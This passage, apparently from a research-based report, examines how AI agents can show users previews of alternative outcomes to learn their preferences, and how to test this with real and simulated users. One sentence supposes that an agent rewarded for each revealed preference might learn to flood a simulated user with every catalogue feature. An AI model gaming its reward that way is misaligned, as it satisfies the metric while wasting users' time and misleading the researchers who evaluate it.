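| 1 | $400 | 7 am | 4 pm | One stop | Nonstop, departure |
| 2 | $430 | 4 pm | 8 pm | Nonstop | Arrival |
| 3 | $600 | Noon | 4 pm | Nonstop | Fare |

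Any two of the four wishes are compatible. The conflict sets are {fare, arrival, nonstop} and {fare, arrival, departure}. The traveller has to give up at least one wish from each set, so they can raise the budget, accept a later arrival, or give up both the nonstop flight and the later departure. Giving up only the nonstop flight wouldn't help, because the second set would still conflict.

Rebecca Eifler and colleagues have developed this kind of explanation for *iterative planning*, in which a user looks at a plan, changes what they are asking for and gets a new plan. When the user asks why a plan doesn't satisfy a particular wish, the system lists what they would have to give up to get it. In crowdsourced studies reported in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022), people with these explanations found better trade-offs than people without them. This is evidence that conflict sets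 help people understand a planning problem, but weaker evidence that they help people settle what they personally want.

A traveller who called $450 an absolute limit may decide to pay $600 once they see these options. They may have set the limit because they assumed $450 would buy a reasonable flight, and the conflict shows that it won't. An agent also needs to explain this kind of conflict when a preference is unachievable, a situation the agents in *ACCORD*'s travel task often handled badly. Before it asks anyone to relax a limit, the agent should check that the conflict is real. If it has overlooked a fourth trip at $440 that meets every wish, it will have persuaded the traveller to spend $160 more than necessary. It should also show every way to resolve the conflict, not just the expensive one.

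### Telling a hard constraint from a strong preference

Suppose a traveller rejects every trip that lands after six. If a $300 discount doesn't change their mind, landing by six is probably worth more than $300 to them, but the agent still can't tell whether any offer would be enough. It can test this in three steps:

1. *Ask what would happen if the trip broke the condition.* "I'd be tired" suggests a preference, and "I'd miss the ceremony" suggests a constraint. The agent should check any facts in the answer, such as when the ceremony begins.
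2. *Show the best trip that breaks the condition beside the best one that keeps it.* If the traveller understands the consequences and picks the trip that breaks it, they have a preference.
3. *If they keep the condition, compare breaking it with not going at all.* Someone who would stay at home rather than land after six has a constraint, at least for this trip. Someone who would still go for the party afterwards has a strong preference.

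The third step is useful because it doesn't depend on finding a large enough discount. It also avoids a series of rising offers, which could wear the traveller down or give them an arbitrary number to anchor on. Their answer is still a prediction about a situation they may never face, so the agent should be cautious about applying it to later trips.

Some firm rules have exceptions. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) describes a simulated car that learns to stay on the road and then meets a pothole blocking its way. If the rule were absolute, the car could never reach its goal. The system instead penalizes leaving the road, so the car can drive around the pothole and return. Similarly, a traveller who rules out overnight flights might accept one in a family emergency, but no ordinary set of previews would reveal that exception.

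The agent often doesn't need to know whether a traveller's refusal to land after six is a constraint or a very strong preference. Both lead to the same booking if no available trip is good enough to change the traveller's mind. The agent can record what it has tested, such as "won't land after six on this trip, even for $300 off", and ask again only if a much better offer appears.

The agent should not run the test when breaking the condition could cause serious harm. If it mistakes a peanut allergy for a dislike, the user could die, whereas the opposite mistake only makes them miss a meal they might have enjoyed. For conditions like these, the agent should follow the robot's rule and keep the feature locked until the user explicitly says otherwise.

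## Showing the futures and reading the response

Once the agent has chosen its previews, it has to decide how to display them and what kind of answer to ask for. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets would cost for 50 children and six adults. The teacher checks the agent's price against the website, confirms it fits the budget and tells the agent to buy. On arrival, the teacher has to pay a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. Checking the one price did not reveal this assumption, since the price was a correct answer to the request. Seeing the resident and non-resident prices together would have shown the teacher that residency mattered.

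### One result or several

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the value of alternatives with 48 people who knew some statistics. The participants considered whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and how size affects the outcome of fights between capuchin monkeys. Analysts can reasonably answer each question in several ways, for example by controlling for different factors. The study used nine analyses of each question, with results ranging from negative to positive.

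Participants stated what they believed, looked at results they thought an AI had generated, and stated their belief again. For one question they saw a single analysis, the one with the lowest or highest result. For the other, half saw three analyses (the lowest, the median and the highest) and half saw all nine.

The researchers measured how much weight people gave to an extreme result, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). Showing several analyses lowered this weight by 0.28 on average, a standardised effect of −0.63. People's final beliefs also tended to be closer to the median of the nine results. But they spent about 138 seconds longer reviewing the results and reported a higher mental load.

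Showing nine analyses instead of three seemed to add little. It lowered the weight by an estimated further 0.08, but with only about 24 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction of 0.25 to an increase of 0.10. The three analyses were also unusually informative because the researchers already had all nine results and could pick the two ends and the middle. An agent would have to simulate many trips to do the same, and trips that differ in price, timing and risk have no obvious middle.

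Without help, people rarely thought of alternatives. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific factor or statistical model. Another ten wanted to change one of these but did not say how.

The experiment measured beliefs about data rather than preferences. Moving towards the median is a sensible response to conflicting analyses, but a traveller who picks the middle of three fares may just be avoiding a decision. The participants also saw the alternatives after the analyses had run, so the study did not test predictions. Because the single result was always extreme, the comparison probably overstates how much a typical single result would mislead people.

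### Steps or outcomes

Many agents show the user a list of steps to approve. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people can judge such lists. Its 248 participants used an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging money and booking flights. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action as it ran, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the six plans contained a flaw.

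On average, about 87% of the participants who could not edit the plans trusted them to produce the right outcome, whether the plans were flawed or correct. The flawed plans were neatly numbered and covered most of what the task required, so their flaws were easy to miss. One participant who could edit the plans "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

One task was to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 US dollars. The plan put both transactions into a single step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one out. None of the participants who had to accept this plan got the right result. A preview of the outcome would have shown only one of the two transactions, and a missing transaction is easier to notice than a step that should have been split in two.

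But people who see an outcome won't necessarily check it. In a task about a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Between 3% and 6% of participants got the right result when the agent ran by itself, and only 22% or 23% did when they could correct each action. An outcome display should therefore list each thing the user asked for beside what the trip provides, so the user doesn't have to remember the request while reading the result.

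Letting people edit the steps fixed the currency task for 10% to 13% of participants, but it lowered the average quality of the three correct plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. Taking part in planning or execution also made people less confident in that stage, and doing both was more demanding.

He and colleagues suggest that the agent first simulate the whole task, and that the user look at the plan and the simulated outcome before deciding whether to revise anything. They did not test this. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the remaining ones may be just as hard to spot in a tidy list.

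Users may still care how the agent reaches the outcome, for instance if it would email their manager. A reasonable default is to show the outcome first, mention any step that affects other people or can't be undone, and let the user expand the other steps.

### Laying out the alternatives

The agent can show each path in full or only where the paths differ. Differences are quicker to read and are enough if the choices are independent, such as a window seat and a vegetarian meal. If an early choice changes what is possible later, the user needs to see more of the path. A different airport, for example, may change the train, the hotel and the arrival time.

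A list of differences also leaves out what the paths have in common. If the aquarium agent had compared three ticket packages, all at the resident price, the list would have omitted the mistaken assumption. The agent should list the assumptions all the paths share, especially any it made without asking. Highlighting differences can also make them seem more important than they are, as happened with the students who overestimated how much their dormitory would affect their happiness.

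Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues displayed the analyses as a grid, with one column for each analysis, one row for each possible choice and the result at the top. Clicking a cell opened an explanation. About two-thirds of participants preferred this display to the single analysis, but several wanted a simpler overview first or clearer marking of the differences.

Two participants wanted to know which analysis the AI preferred. One of them also wanted to keep the alternatives in view, in case they disagreed with its choice. A recommendation saves the user work, but it makes their choice weaker evidence of what they want, because some people will simply follow it. An agent trying to learn about the user can wait until they have chosen before giving its own view, but it should point out serious problems with an option straight away. Even without a recommendation, the agent influences the user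 by selecting which options to show.

When to show alternatives depends on what the agent can undo. He and Lim would show them before the agent acts, while Path Maps show them afterwards. Showing them afterwards lets the agent work without interruptions and gives the user real results instead of predictions. This suits work the user can throw away, such as drafts, data analyses and changes to a copy of a codebase, but not purchases. In the aquarium task, the agent can look up prices by itself, show the ones that depend on residency, and wait for an answer before it pays.

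### What current products show

Coding agents show how companies handle these choices. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a plan mode. In this mode, the agent explores the code and writes a plan, but normally can't edit anything until the user approves the plan. The user can approve it and let the agent continue without routine prompts, approve it but review each edit, or keep planning and explain what should change. They can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it.

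xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends planning for ambiguous architecture, unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and skipping it for renames and obvious bug fixes. xAI's agent can also start planning on its own when a task looks ambiguous. This is a rough version of the value-of-information rule.

In both products, the user reviews a plan of steps. This lets them correct the agent's approach, but it has the weakness that He and colleagues found, because the user has to work out what the steps will lead to.

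Anthropic has also made it easier for users to postpone review. On its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions, Claude Code now normally starts in auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions. This mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. An Anthropic course page describes users moving from watching individual edits to reviewing finished work after longer sessions, and suggests tracking how often the finished change still matches the saved plan. If users won't see anything else until the work is done, approving the plan may be their only chance to mention a missing requirement in time.

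Agents that operate websites and phones have a similar gap. For *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2026), Liang, Barik and colleagues reviewed 11 such agents, interviewed practitioners and sorted the design choices into 21 subcategories. These include previewing the next action, presenting and editing a plan, and asking permission before high-impact actions. None covers comparing the outcomes of alternative plans.

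People also differ in how much they want to see. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 ways users' preferences about the interaction itself may vary, including how often the agent should ask for confirmation and how much of its work it should reveal. Adapting to these preferences raised the agents' average ratings by 7.6%, but the users were simulated and language models gave the ratings. An agent can adapt its previews in the same way, by showing fewer to someone who always takes the first acceptable trip.

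### What each response supports

The agent also has to decide how the user can respond.

| Response | What the agent can infer | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | The user prefers this option to the others on the screen | The reason, and whether a better option exists |
| Ranking | How the user compares every pair of options shown | The reasons, and which options are acceptable |
| Critique | Which feature to change, and usually in which direction | How far to change it, and what the user would give up |
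| Edit | A specific change the user wants | Whether they noticed the parts they left alone |
| Rejection | Something about the option is unacceptable or not good enough | Which feature is responsible |

Choosing one option is the easiest response to give and is often enough to finish the task. A ranking gives the agent more information, since three options allow six rankings but only three choices. However, people may not think carefully about the order of options they would never take, so the agent should give less weight to the bottom of a long list.

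Critiques and edits can reveal a feature that the agent doesn't record. If the traveller says "I need somewhere to put my skis", the agent learns that luggage matters, even if it compared the flights only on price and delay risk.

Users should also be able to say that two options are about equal, or that none will do.

An edit can misrepresent a user's preferences because it starts from the agent's draft. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier benchmark for this in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*. In that benchmark, a simulated user either accepted a piece of writing or edited it. Acceptance did not show whether a draft met 65% of the user's preferences or all of them, and the draft influenced the user's edits. In their own benchmark, the user and the agent write separately, and the agent compares the results.

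A traveller can't produce a flight for comparison, but the agent could ask for a one-sentence description of a good trip before showing any previews, then compare that description with the traveller's later choice. If the description already mentioned avoiding short connections, the previews did not create that preference.

### Three explanations for one choice

Suppose the traveller chooses path B over path A. The two flights differ in price and delay risk, but path A also leaves at 6:30 in the morning and is with a different airline. The traveller may have chosen B to avoid the risk, the early start or the airline, so the agent looks for a third flight and finds path G.

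| Path | Fare | Risk of delay | Departure | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | 30% | 6:30 am | First |
| B | $450 | 0% | 10 am | Second |
| G | $425 | 15% | 6:30 am | Second |

If the traveller has only one of these reasons and otherwise prefers the cheaper flight, each explanation predicts a different ranking.

| Reason for choosing B over A | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|
| Dislikes the risk of delay | B, G, A |
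| Dislikes leaving early | B, A, G |
| Dislikes the first airline | G, B, A |

By the earlier average-cost calculation, a traveller who would pay $50 to remove a 30% risk should pay $25 to halve it, so they prefer G to A and, for the same reason, B to G. Someone who dislikes early departures gains nothing from G, which leaves at the same time as A and costs more. Someone who dislikes the first airline can avoid it for $25 with G instead of $50 with B.

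If the agent asks only for a choice, picking G suggests that the traveller dislikes the airline, while picking B leaves the other two explanations open. A full ranking separates all three, but a traveller who dislikes both the airline and the early start could give the same ranking, B, G, A, as someone who dislikes risk. The agent should therefore ask why the traveller prefers B to G before it draws a conclusion.

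It should do this only if the answer could change a later booking, such as the return flight. Otherwise, it can buy the ticket and record that it doesn't know the reason.

### Checking an inferred preference

An agent can test an explanation against past behaviour as well as new previews. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024), in *PREDICT*, describe an early method for doing this with a language model:

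1. The agent attempts a task using the preferences it has inferred so far, which produces a candidate trajectory.
2. It compares this trajectory with what the user did. If they differ, the language model revises the preferences to explain the difference, and the agent tries again, up to three times.
3. The model splits the preferences into separate components.
4. It scores each component against the user's earlier examples, from −2 if an example strongly contradicts it to +2 if the example strongly confirms it. The agent drops any component whose average is below 0.25, provided it has checked at least two examples.

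Splitting a rule into components lets the agent discard a mistaken part and keep the rest. For example, "wants a late flight with a long layover" becomes two components. If the traveller has often taken early flights with long layovers, the agent can drop the preference for late flights and keep the one for long layovers.

The researchers tested PREDICT on writing tasks and in a small grid world, where simulated users collected objects according to their shape and colour. Each user in the grid world had four likes and dislikes in total. The match between the inferred and true preferences averaged 0.49, where 1 is perfect. An agent that found two of the four preferences and added no wrong ones would score about the same. A simpler version of PREDICT scored 0.41.

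Checking against earlier examples improved behaviour by 1.6 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the task, on a scale where 0% is an agent with no preferences and 100% is one that knew the true preferences. The full method used about six times as much text as the simpler one. No human users took part.

The team's 2025 paper introduced a successor called PROSE, which refines a description of the user's writing preferences and removes the parts that earlier samples don't support. It improved the writing by 33% over CIPHER, an earlier method that learned from users' edits. Giving the model the original writing samples along with the description worked up to 9% better than giving it the samples alone. This suggests a travel agent should keep the traveller's choices as well as the rules it infers from them, since a short rule can omit something important.

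These checks can wrongly remove a new preference. If one past trip gives a rule some support (+1) and four have nothing to do with it (0), the average is 0.2, so PREDICT would drop the rule. Earlier trips may be irrelevant because the traveller never faced the choice, or because the traveller formed the preference only today, after seeing a preview. The agent should average only the trips on which the rule could have affected the decision. If a past trip contradicts a preference, the traveller may have formed the preference after that trip, so the agent should ask whether they have changed their mind.

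Neither method has been shown to recognize where a preference applies. In the earlier writing benchmark, the same user had different preferences for different topics, and the agent had to work out which applied. The team's own tests avoided this difficulty by treating each topic as a separate, known user. An agent that books travel would have to distinguish the same person's work trips from their family holidays.

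### Recording what the agent learned

Before saving a rule, the agent should check it with the user. A prediction about a particular case is a better test than a statement like "You prefer safe flights", which is too vague to be useful and which most people would agree with. The agent could instead ask, "Your return flight has a similar short connection. Should I pay $40 more for a longer one?" The traveller can disagree without defending their earlier choice. The question also checks whether the rule leads to the right action, much as PREDICT does with a candidate trajectory.

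The agent should also ask how widely the rule applies. The traveller might pay for a longer connection before a meeting but take the risk on the way home. Until it knows, the agent should limit the rule to the situation in which it learned it. The record for this booking might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Shown | Paths A, B and G, in that order, with no recommendation |
| Response | Ranked them B, G, A, and said "I can't walk in late" |
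| Inferred rule | Will pay more to avoid a short connection before a meeting |
| Scope | Outbound flights on work trips |
| Status | Tentative, based on one booking |
| Still unknown | How much they would pay, and whether they mind early departures |

The first two rows are facts and the others are interpretations, so the agent can revise the rule later without losing the evidence. The record also shows that the agent gave no recommendation, which makes the ranking more informative. It leaves out the $167 figure from the earlier calculation because people's dollar valuations are less stable than their choices.

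A rule becomes firmer when the user confirms it, explains what would happen if the agent broke it, or makes the same choice in a different situation. The agent should treat a safety condition, such as an allergy, as firm from the first mention.

The user should be able to see, correct and delete these records. The PREDICT paper warns that inferring someone's preferences can invade their privacy, and recommends getting their explicit consent first.

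A tentative rule should change the order of the options without removing any. If the agent wrongly concludes that the traveller dislikes the first airline and stops showing its flights, the traveller will never choose one, and their later bookings will seem to confirm the mistake. The agent can avoid this by occasionally including a good flight that breaks the rule.

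## Testing whether previews improved the result

Travellers who compare three flights and book one often say they are happy with it, but this is weak evidence that the previews helped, because they might have been just as happy with the flight the agent would have booked by itself. To test previews, researchers have to decide what counts as a better result, then compare people who saw previews with people who didn't.

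### What a better result could mean

| Measure | How to record it | If the preference formed during the session |
|---|---|---|
| Broken constraints | Check the booking against the facts, and ask the traveller afterwards what went wrong | Still useful |
| Match with earlier preferences | Ask for preferences before the session, and score the booking against them | Covers only what the traveller already wanted |
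| Satisfaction | Ask after the trip instead of at the time of booking | Useful, but the previews may have created the wish that the trip satisfied |
| Reversals | Count cancellations and changes, and ask the reason for each | Still useful |
| Time and effort | Time everything the traveller does, including later corrections | Still useful |

Each measure can mislead on its own. An agent that books nothing breaks no constraints. Reversals may be rare because nobody noticed the mistakes, or because changing a ticket costs too much.

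A record of earlier preferences is the fairest test of whether the agent found something the traveller had forgotten to mention, but it is a poor test of triggered preferences. The traveller to Japan would not have mentioned maple leaves beforehand, so a trip planned around them could score worse than an ordinary one. Writing the record can also prompt new preferences, much as a checklist reminded the MBA students of objectives they had missed. Researchers can measure this effect by asking only a random half of the participants to write one.

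It is better to measure satisfaction after the trip, because Liang and colleagues found that immediate ratings of shopping advice could rise while the purchases got worse. But even a later rating is not enough if the previews changed what the traveller wanted. Someone who wanted extra legroom only after seeing three comfortable seats may enjoy the seat and still think $120 was too much, so researchers should also ask travellers whether they would pay the same price again.

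They can also show each traveller the flight the agent would have booked without any input, and ask whether the traveller would now choose it over the one they picked. People may defend the choice they made, so this comparison works better for things they can try without being told which version is which, such as social media feeds.

Effort is difficult to combine with success in a single score. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, replay recorded coding sessions with new agents and simulated users, and score each replay as

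share of goals met × (messages from the real user + 1) / (messages from the simulated user + 1)

The count leaves out the opening request. Suppose the real user sent five further messages. An agent that meets 80% of the goals after five messages scores 80, while one that meets only 60% after two messages scores 60 × 6/3, or 120. A user who needed all the goals met would prefer the first agent. The formula also counts a reply to three long previews as no more work than a reply to a one-line question. A test of previews should report success and time separately.

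### When the user and the answer key disagree

Many tests of agents check success automatically, and the results can differ a good deal from what users think. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that compares the final state of a database with the expected one. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

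A fixed answer key can reject an acceptable solution that its writer did not think of, and later audits found faults in some of the benchmark's tasks and checks. But a user may overlook a wrong date. In a test of previews, bookings should be checked against the facts for broken constraints, such as arriving in time for the wedding, and the traveller should judge whether the trip suited them.

### Why simulated users can give a circular result

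Trials with people are slow and expensive, so most tests of preference elicitation use simulated users. In a typical setup, from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o plays a user with fixed hidden preferences, a second model asks questions, and GPT-4o also judges whether the result fits the preferences. In one example, the user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. One assistant discovered the spice restriction with its third question, while another asked about regional dishes and festivals first and needed five. Success rates across the benchmark ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on factors such as the topic and the number of hidden preferences.

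In these tests, researchers give a simulated user a preference and a rule for when to reveal it, then measure whether the agent finds the preference. The rule can determine which method wins. Suppose a simulated traveller wants a checked bag but hasn't said so. If they mention it whenever the agent asks about luggage, a question works as well as a preview and takes less effort. If they mention it only after seeing a fare that includes a bag, the preview always wins. Because researchers wrote both rules, neither result is evidence of how real travellers behave.

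The simulated users in *ACCORD* and in the writing experiments of Kim and colleagues also follow rules that the researchers wrote. Training can make the circularity worse. An agent rewarded for every preference it reveals might learn to list every feature in the catalogue, because a simulated user doesn't tire of reading.

Researchers can reduce the problem by testing each method under several rules, including some that its designers did not see. A method that performs best under all of them is less likely to be tuned to just one. But the rules may all rest on the same mistaken assumption about people, so researchers also need to compare the simulated users with real ones.

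### How closely simulated users match people

Zhou and colleagues compared people with simulated users by having 31 language models play the same customers, served by the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users tended to be more cooperative and to give more information at once. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. An agent that performs well with simulated users may have had little practice at finding what a real user leaves out.

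Making the simulated users more realistic was difficult. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people lowered the agent's success below the human level, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role. In a small experiment with another model, a prompt based on the study's findings made some behaviours more humanlike but lowered the overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

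An average success rate can also hide large errors. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks from the same benchmark, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They defined difficulty by how often an agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user, so the average success rate in simulation was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%, but the gap between the two rates at each level of difficulty, averaged across the levels, was about 15 percentage points. The agent had never completed the hardest tasks with the simulated user, but it completed 30.8% of them with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39% of the time with people.

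Part of this difference may come from the way the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that completes a task 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "hardest" tasks may be ones the agent failed by chance. The choice of tasks doesn't explain why the simulation was less accurate for some people than for others. The average difference was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, who also had less success with the agent.

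The success rate also depended on which model simulated the user. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. An improvement of a few points in a simulated test of previews could therefore disappear if a different model played the user.

Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They traced 62% of the failures with people to the user, compared with 40% of those with simulated users. People misunderstood instructions or followed only part of them. People might also misread a preview that a simulated user would read correctly, and a test with simulated users would miss this.

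Simulated users do better when researchers want to rank assistants and already know a lot about the people being simulated. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or documents. They gave simulated users profiles of how these people wrote and interacted and, for documents, what they preferred. A language model rated the assistants in the simulated conversations, and the researchers compared its ratings with people's.

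| Task | Correlation without profiles | Correlation with profiles | Cost per simulated conversation | Cost per human conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths tutoring | 0.61 | 0.77 | $0.09 | $5.33 |
| Document creation | 0.55 | 0.70 | $0.10 | $6.50 |

The saving is large, but the profiles came from the same conversations that supplied the human ratings. The result shows that a simulated user can imitate someone whose conversation the researchers already have, which is easier than predicting how a new user will respond. The correlations also measure whether the simulated and human ratings put the assistants in a similar order, so they could be high even if the simulation overrated every assistant.

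### Replaying a real user's session

*SWE-WhatIf* takes its hidden preferences from recorded coding sessions with real users instead of inventing them. A language model reads each session and lists what the user wanted, what they accepted or rejected, and what led to each request. A simulated user then uses this list to respond to a new agent. For example, if the real user objected because the agent committed a change (saved it to the project's history) too early, the simulated user objects only if the new agent does the same.

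Kim and colleagues tested this on 89 sessions. They told one agent to repeat the actions the real user had objected to, and another to avoid them. On the score that combines success and effort, the agent that avoided them won 66.3% of the time, counting ties as half a win. With three other kinds of simulated user, it won 51% to 56% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

They also recruited 16 people who use coding agents and replayed part of one session from each person with three agents. Participants marked 49% of the replies from simulated versions of themselves as "Sounds like me", 38% as "Partly" and 13% as "Not like me". Some found the replies too formal or too insistent.

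The replays gave these participants previews of how different agents would handle their own work. After reading them, 14 of the 16 changed their ranking of the agents, and 10 changed their first choice. Many concluded that a smaller, cheaper model would have been good enough. The study did not measure whether they later worked better with the agents they had come to prefer.

The method suits preferences that a user expressed somewhere in a recording. It can't test whether a preview would prompt a new preference, because the simulated user asks only for things the real user asked for. If a new agent showed the simulated developer a useful feature that the original agent had never mentioned, the simulated developer would ignore it.

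### When looking for preferences makes the answer worse

Trying to find out what someone wants can do harm. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PREFDISCO*, gave 21 language models problems in mathematics, science and social reasoning. Each problem came from a simulated user with hidden preferences about the explanation, such as how much jargon it should contain. The models answered under three conditions: knowing nothing about the user, after a chance to ask up to five questions, and with the preferences in the prompt. The researchers then calculated

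100 × (score after asking − score knowing nothing) / (score with preferences given − score knowing nothing)

If an answer scores 3.0 out of 5 when the model has no information about the user, 4.0 when it has the user's preferences and 2.8 after questions, the result is −20, meaning the questions made the answer suit the user less well.

This happened in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task, or 29%. Six of the 61 were practically ties, less than one point below zero, but the worst was −50.4. The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average. Models that asked more tended to match the preferences better, but forcing models to ask more made them match worse in mathematics and science.

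The models' accuracy in solving problems also fell, from 65.2% when they knew nothing about the user to 60.1% after they asked questions. It was 61.8% when they were given the preferences at the start, so about two-thirds of the loss occurred without any questions. Following the preferences seems to have interfered with the models' reasoning, especially in mathematics.

These results are limited evidence about previews. All the users were simulated, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the preferences concerned the style of an explanation. An AI travel agent could still make a similar mistake by learning that a user likes a relaxed first day but forgetting their train. A test of previews therefore needs a comparison group in which the agent acts without asking, and a separate check that the agent did the basic task correctly.

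### A trial of the central claim

The central claim is that people get better results when they compare simulated futures before an agent acts. A trial could test it with people who are about to book a trip that they will really take:

1. *Recruit travellers who face a real choice.* The available trips should differ in ways that people might care about. Participants spend their own money, or a fixed budget from which they keep whatever is left.
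2. *Assign them at random to four groups.* The agent books at once, asks up to three questions, shows one preview, or shows three. A traveller who sees a single preview can accept it or say what to change.
3. *Keep everything else the same.* Every group uses the same model, fares and booking tools, and can cancel free of charge for a day.
4. *Save the predictions.* If a trip goes badly, the researchers can then tell whether the preview was wrong or the agent misread the traveller's response.
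5. *Follow up after the trip.* The main question is whether the traveller would make the same booking again. The researchers also check for broken constraints and add up the time each person spent.
6. *Ask again several months later.* This helps to show whether a preference that formed during the session lasted.

The group with one preview is important because previews give the traveller facts as well as options to compare. If one preview works as well as three, the benefit may come from learning about the short connection rather than from comparing options. If asking questions works as well as showing three previews, the extra simulation and reading are hard to justify.

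The number of participants depends on the size of the improvement the trial needs to detect. Suppose 60% of travellers would make the same booking again after answering questions, and 75% would after seeing three previews. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called 80% power, and at most a 5% chance of finding one when none exists. The number needed in each group is

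n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.75 and p is their average, 0.675. This gives about 152 people per group, or 608 across all four groups. Detecting smaller differences requires far more people.

| Would make the same booking again | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% and 75% | 152 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,251 |

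If the researchers compare the three-preview group with each of the other three groups, they have three chances to find a difference by luck. A simple correction divides the 5% significance level by three, which raises the requirement for the first row to 203 people per group. If a fifth of participants don't answer the follow-up, the trial would need to start with about 1,000 people. It could detect a 15-point advantage of three previews over questions, but would probably miss a 5-point advantage of three previews over one.

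Several earlier experiments used parts of this design. People did real writing with Kim and colleagues' assistants, but with 25 people per group, an increase from 60% must reach about 93% for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Popowski and colleagues' interviewer offered examples and questions together, so the effect of the examples alone is unclear. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared showing one result with showing several, but not for a choice that had consequences for the participants.

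### Signs of failure in a deployed system

A company that already shows previews can look for problems in its own records without waiting for a trial.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Prices or delays often differ from the preview | The data are out of date, or a language model guessed them |
| Users like a booking at first and regret it after the trip | The previews end too early or make options look better than they are |
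| Most users pick whichever option comes first | The order is steering them, or they are not reading the rest |
| Users often reject every option | The agent has missed a constraint, or the options are too alike |
| The agent makes the same booking whatever the user picks | The previews have no value for that decision |
| Users keep making the same correction | The agent doesn't record the relevant feature, or applies a saved rule too widely |
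| Scores rise with simulated users but not with customers | Training has fitted the simulated users' rule for revealing preferences |
| Results are much worse for one group of customers | The company tested the system on people, or simulated users, unlike them |
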